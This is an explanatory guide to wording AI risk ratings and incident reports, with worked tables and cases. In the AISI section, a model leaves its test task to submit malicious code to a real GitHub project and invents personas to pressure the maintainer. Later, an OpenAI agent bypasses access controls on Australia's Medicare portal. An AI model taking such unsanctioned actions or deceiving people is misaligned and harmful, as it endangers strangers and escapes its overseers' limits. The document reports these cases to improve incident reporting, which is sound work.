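| Amount of use and conditions | One year, about 2 million conversations, with identity checks in place |
| Level of each event | About 2 leaks and 10 injuries |
| Rule for combining them | Add the expected numbers, and count an incident that is both a leak and an injury once |
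| Overall level | About 12 serious events a year |
| Meaning of the words | "Low": fewer than 1 serious event a year; "medium": 1 to 10; "high": more than 10 |
| Overall rating | High |
| Left out | Wrong refunds (about 4,000 a year, reported separately); privacy harms other than leaks, and discrimination (not assessed) |

A company without numerical estimates can still give a single rating if it states how it combined the ratings of the individual events. For example, it could write "the highest rating among the listed events is low", which is true whenever every event is rated low, instead of "the overall risk is low", which may be false even then.

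The agent that the company called "low risk" is rated "high" on this scale. The company could get its old rating back by defining "low" as fewer than one serious event per 100,000 conversations, since 12 events in 2 million conversations is well below that. It should therefore set both the scale and the exposure unit in advance. Whatever the rating, the form would still show the two leaks and the ten injuries.

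## Wording an incident report

In May, the company's agent confuses two customers who have the same name and sends one woman's home address and phone number to the other. The company publishes this notice:

> We recently identified an isolated issue with our AI agent. No customers were harmed, and the risk remains low.

Nobody could learn from this that an address had leaked. An incident report has to distinguish three things, and the company has conflated them.

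| Part of the report | Entry for this incident |
|---|---|
| The event that occurred | The agent sent one customer's address and phone number to another customer. |
| The worse event that could have followed | Somebody uses the details to defraud her. |
| The level of risk assessed beforehand | In January, the company estimated one leak per million conversations, or about two a year. |

"No customers were harmed" presumably refers to the fraud, and "the risk remains low" to the January estimate. The company has described the event that happened only as an "issue". A campaigner could make the opposite mistake by writing about the fraud as if it had happened.

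### "The risk was low, and it happened"

Suppose a spokesman defends the January report by saying that the risk was low and the leak happened anyway. His claim can be true on the probabilistic account, but on the modal account it is false because the leak happened.

If statements about the future are already true or false, then on the modal account "the risk is low" was false when the company wrote it in January, even though the leak had not happened yet and nobody could have known the statement was false. Using Pritchard's distinction between actual and assessed risk, the company can still say that its assessment was reasonable.

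On the normic account, the spokesman would probably be wrong too, because a mix-up between two customers with the same name hardly needs a special explanation.

The company doesn't have to settle this dispute before it publishes a notice, because some wordings are accurate on either account.

| Wording | Probabilistic account | Modal account |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk of this leak was low." | Can be true | False, because the leak occurred |
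| "The leak shows that the risk was high." | Does not follow from one leak | True, but equally true of anything that happens |
| "In January, we assessed the risk as low." | True if the company did so | True if the company did so |
| "In January, we estimated two leaks a year. This is the first we know of since then." | Can be true | Can be true |

The last wording is the best because readers can check it. By mid-May, the agent had handled about 730,000 conversations. If the estimate was right and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak by then was 52%, so a single leak is no reason to doubt the estimate. The chance of five or more was about 1 in 1,000. After five leaks, "the risk was low, and it happened" would be a poor excuse, even though the probabilistic account doesn't rule it out.

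The phrase "that we know of" also matters, because the company learned of this leak only from the recipient's report. If one recipient in five reports such a mistake, five leaks would produce about one report.

### Which events people have to report

Official definitions of an incident also name events, but they differ over whether harm must have occurred. In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, distinguished an "AI incident" from an "AI hazard". The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers developers of the most powerful models, defines a "critical safety incident".

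| Term | Events it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | An AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Left out |
| AI hazard (OECD) | An event involving an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Included |
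| Serious incident (EU) | An AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Left out |
| Critical safety incident (California) | Someone dies or suffers an injury because of tampering with a model's weights, their theft or a loss of control over the model; a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; or a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Left out, except for the deception |

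(A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

The OECD's definitions have no legal force and set no deadline. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, so the date for a given system may be later. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) points out that providers of high-risk systems report to the authorities, not to the public.

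California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of such an incident omits some serious near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights when nobody has yet been hurt. The deception clause is an exception because it requires no harm, but it doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it.

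The leaked address could be an incident under the OECD's definition and a serious one under the EU's, because both include breaches of laws that protect basic rights, such as data protection law. The company probably has no duty to report it under the AI Act, since an agent that answers customers' questions is unlikely to be in the high-risk class, but data protection law may well require a report. If a filter had blocked the message, the only term in the table that could fit would be "AI hazard", which nobody has to report.

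### An attack that one maintainer stopped

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found that in 10 of the runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026).

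In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which hides harmful code in software that other people use. It submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Then it invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

How grave this was depends on which event one has in mind.

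| Event | Did it occur? | Description |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious code harms people outside the test | AISI found no evidence of it | No "real-world harm" (AISI) |
| The model deceives a real person with fake identities | It tried, but the maintainer refused the code | "A severe form of dishonesty" (Anthropic) |
| Agents in a test act against real people outside it | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs | "A serious incident" (AISI) |

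Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's phrase about dishonesty. All three descriptions can be true at once. Lying to the maintainer was dishonest whether or not the lie worked, and AISI has reason to worry about any agent that leaves its assigned task to attack strangers. But someone who read only "no real-world harm" would picture a very different event from someone who read only "serious incident".

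AISI also uses "serious incident" differently from the EU. The attack would not meet the AI Act's definition because it caused no death, serious damage or breach of rights. It doesn't seem to meet California's definition either, because Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer, not its own developer. The OECD's term "AI hazard" fits the attack best.

AISI's statements about harm became firmer over time. In August, it wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced" any. Its technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, includes the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge". In October, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". The August wordings covered only what investigators had found, so they left open the possibility of undetected harm, which the October wording rules out. Almost three more months of work may well justify the change, but an author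 who makes such a change should state what the investigators checked in the meantime.

Whether a report can accurately say "no harm" also depends on the threshold for harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the unsanctioned actions "impacted real people and organizations". The maintainer had to deal with the fake accounts, and GitHub and AISI had to clean up what the agent left behind. "No harm" is accurate here only if wasted time and attempted deception fall below the threshold.

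The rate depends on whether one counts actions or runs. AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but cautions that these were not 19 separate incidents. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%). For Mythos 5 alone, the figure is 9 of 43 runs (21%), and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 1 of 35 (3%). None of these is the rate for ordinary users, who don't get the models in this configuration.

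AISI also reports its earlier risk assessment, which incident reports often leave out. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The judgement may have been reasonable for those earlier models, but it was a mistake to keep relying on it for much more capable ones.

Anthropic's first public response was less informative. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely. That statement would fit almost any incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes this and some earlier incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems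 with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers need to know these causes, but a report also needs to state the event, because motivated reasoning could lead to a wrong answer in a spreadsheet or to an attack on a stranger's software.

### Describing a near miss

A near miss is an event in which a named harm could easily have happened but did not. Readers can't tell from "The attack was unsuccessful" whether the attack was a near miss, because a reliable safeguard may have stopped it, or somebody may just have happened to be paying attention. The report should therefore name the harm and state what prevented it.

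AISI does this well for the supply-chain attack. The maintainer caught the malicious code and didn't give in to the fake accounts. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so perhaps it would have stopped if it had understood that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, the agent relies on a summary of its own earlier work. The researchers edited this summary just before the point at which the agent submits the code, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real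 person with no connection to the test.

Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So an explicit ban, which AISI had not given in the original test, would probably have helped, but better information about the maintainer probably would not have. Without this experiment, an author might have written that the model attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, which would make the near miss look much easier to prevent.

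Järviniemi and colleagues note that such bans usually appear in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, so the rate of 3 in 25 may not apply to a ban given in an ordinary instruction.

The author also has to choose how bad the worse event should be, because almost any incident could lead to a disaster if enough else went wrong. For the supply-chain attack, a report could go as far as the next harmful step after approval, someone running the code, without speculating about a national power cut. It helps to list the steps that remained, which here were the maintainer approving the code and somebody running a version that contained it.

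When a system is in constant use, its operators can also count near misses. In the customer agent design with a looser identity check and a message filter, about 2,000 requests a year come from the wrong person. The identity check lets 50 of these through. The filter then blocks 48 messages, which are near misses, and the other two become leaks.

Suppose a software update doubles the share of wrong requests that pass the identity check. The company looks at its figures after three months.

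| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected leaks in three months | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one leak | 39% | 63% |
| Expected blocked messages in three months | 12 | 24 |
| Chance of 20 or more blocked messages | 2% | 82% |

The company could infer very little from a single leak, since one occurs in 39% of such periods. Twenty blocked messages would be a strong sign that something had changed. A company that records only the incidents it has to report would miss this warning. But if the filter gets worse instead, more messages leak and fewer are blocked, so the company has to test the filter separately.

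### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026).

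Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed access controls and that Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A judgement about how serious the incident was could refer to the intrusion or to what followed from the agent's access to the files, and one can be more serious than the other. If a burglar breaks into a government office and reads only an unimportant memo, he has done little damage, but the government would still want to know how he got in.

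Some of the anger was about OpenAI taking nearly three months to tell the government, which Albanese considered "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay was OpenAI's own conduct and would have been just as long if the agent had opened no files. A report on the breach should therefore say when the intrusion happened, when OpenAI discovered it and when OpenAI told the government. Without the discovery date, readers can't tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) covers emails and text messages that revealed delays in Canberra as well, so the report should also say when the government told the public.

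Nearly three months is about six times the 15 days that both the EU and California allow, but those limits may not apply. The breach doesn't seem to meet California's definition, and whether it meets the EU's depends on what was in the files. "Non-public" could describe a table of national totals that the government hadn't released yet or the medical history of a named patient. Many people who hear "Medicare breach" will think of patients' records, so an author should state which kind of file the agent opened.

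*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. No one has yet established whether it did, so this is different from a near miss, in which investigators know that the harm did not happen. A report should list such events as unresolved and state what would settle them, such as the results of the forensic investigation that Albanese ordered.

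### What companies had told their investors

An incident is also a chance to compare what happened with the risks the company had named in advance. Allmendinger and colleagues did this in November 2026 using companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Companies must disclose *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

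The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems. They used an AI model to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with those of a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings from both before and after, the researchers checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterwards disclosed it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

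| Had a company disclosed this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

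Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms in their filings mainly when the harms could cost them money. Their data fit this explanation, but they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose type a company had disclosed at some point, the passages in the filings name only the company as a victim, for example through fines or lost revenue.

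Companies can also claim to have foreseen more incidents when the event is described more broadly. With 24 types of risk, 50% of incidents were of a type that no company involved had disclosed. The figure falls to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% if a warning about any harm from AI counts. Even the count with 24 types is generous to the companies, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

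Few companies became more specific after an incident. Among the 845 incidents whose type they had disclosed both before and after, companies left the disclosure unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all 1,901 incidents. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors. Saying that the event "could" happen may be literally true, since it could happen again, but most readers will infer that it hasn't happened yet.

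Disclosure has improved since 2022, when 68% of incidents were of a type that no company involved had disclosed. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. An undisclosed incident doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because one misleading image in Google's search results may not matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. The study also relies on incidents that journalists noticed, and it leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the time of most of their incidents.

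Many developers don't even name a type of risk. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined the descriptions that developers attach to their work on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. As of July 2024, 64,116 descriptions had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of these sections contained no substantive information about risk. In most cases, the developer had left the template's request for details in place.

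### Rewriting the company's notice

The company could replace its notice about an "isolated issue" with this one:

> On 14 May, our AI agent sent one customer's home address and phone number to another customer with the same name. We have informed the customer whose details we disclosed. The recipient reported the message that day and told us she had deleted it. We know of no fraud or other misuse, but only her honesty prevented it. In January, we estimated one such leak per million conversations, or about two a year. This is the first leak we know of this year, after about 730,000 conversations. Our tests included no customers with the same name, so we have withdrawn the estimate. We are searching our logs for similar cases and will publish the result by 30 June.

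The new notice contains no risk level because the company no longer has one it can defend. Companies probably write notices like the old one because the new kind is more embarrassing.

Someone who checks such notices can look for wordings that often hide a missing event or put a different one in its place.

| Wording | Possible problem | What to ask the author |
|---|---|---|
| "An issue with our agent" | No event | What did the agent do, and to whom? |
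| "A misconfiguration" | A cause instead of an event | What happened as a result? |
| "No payment details leaked" | An event that did not occur instead of one that did | What did leak? |
| "No customers were harmed" | No threshold for harm | Which harms did you look for, and how? |
| "The attempt was unsuccessful" | No barrier | What stopped it, and would that work again? |
| "AI agents could disclose personal data" | A possible event instead of an actual one | Has yours already done so? |
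| "An isolated case" | No amount of use | One case in how many conversations, and how would you find others? |
| "The risk remains low" | No event, and perhaps an outdated estimate | The risk of what, and have you revised the figure since the incident? |

Readers can detect some substitutions only by comparing the notice with the company's last evaluation report. If that report gave the risk of a leak and the notice gives the number of customers who suffered fraud, the company has changed the event from a leak to fraud.
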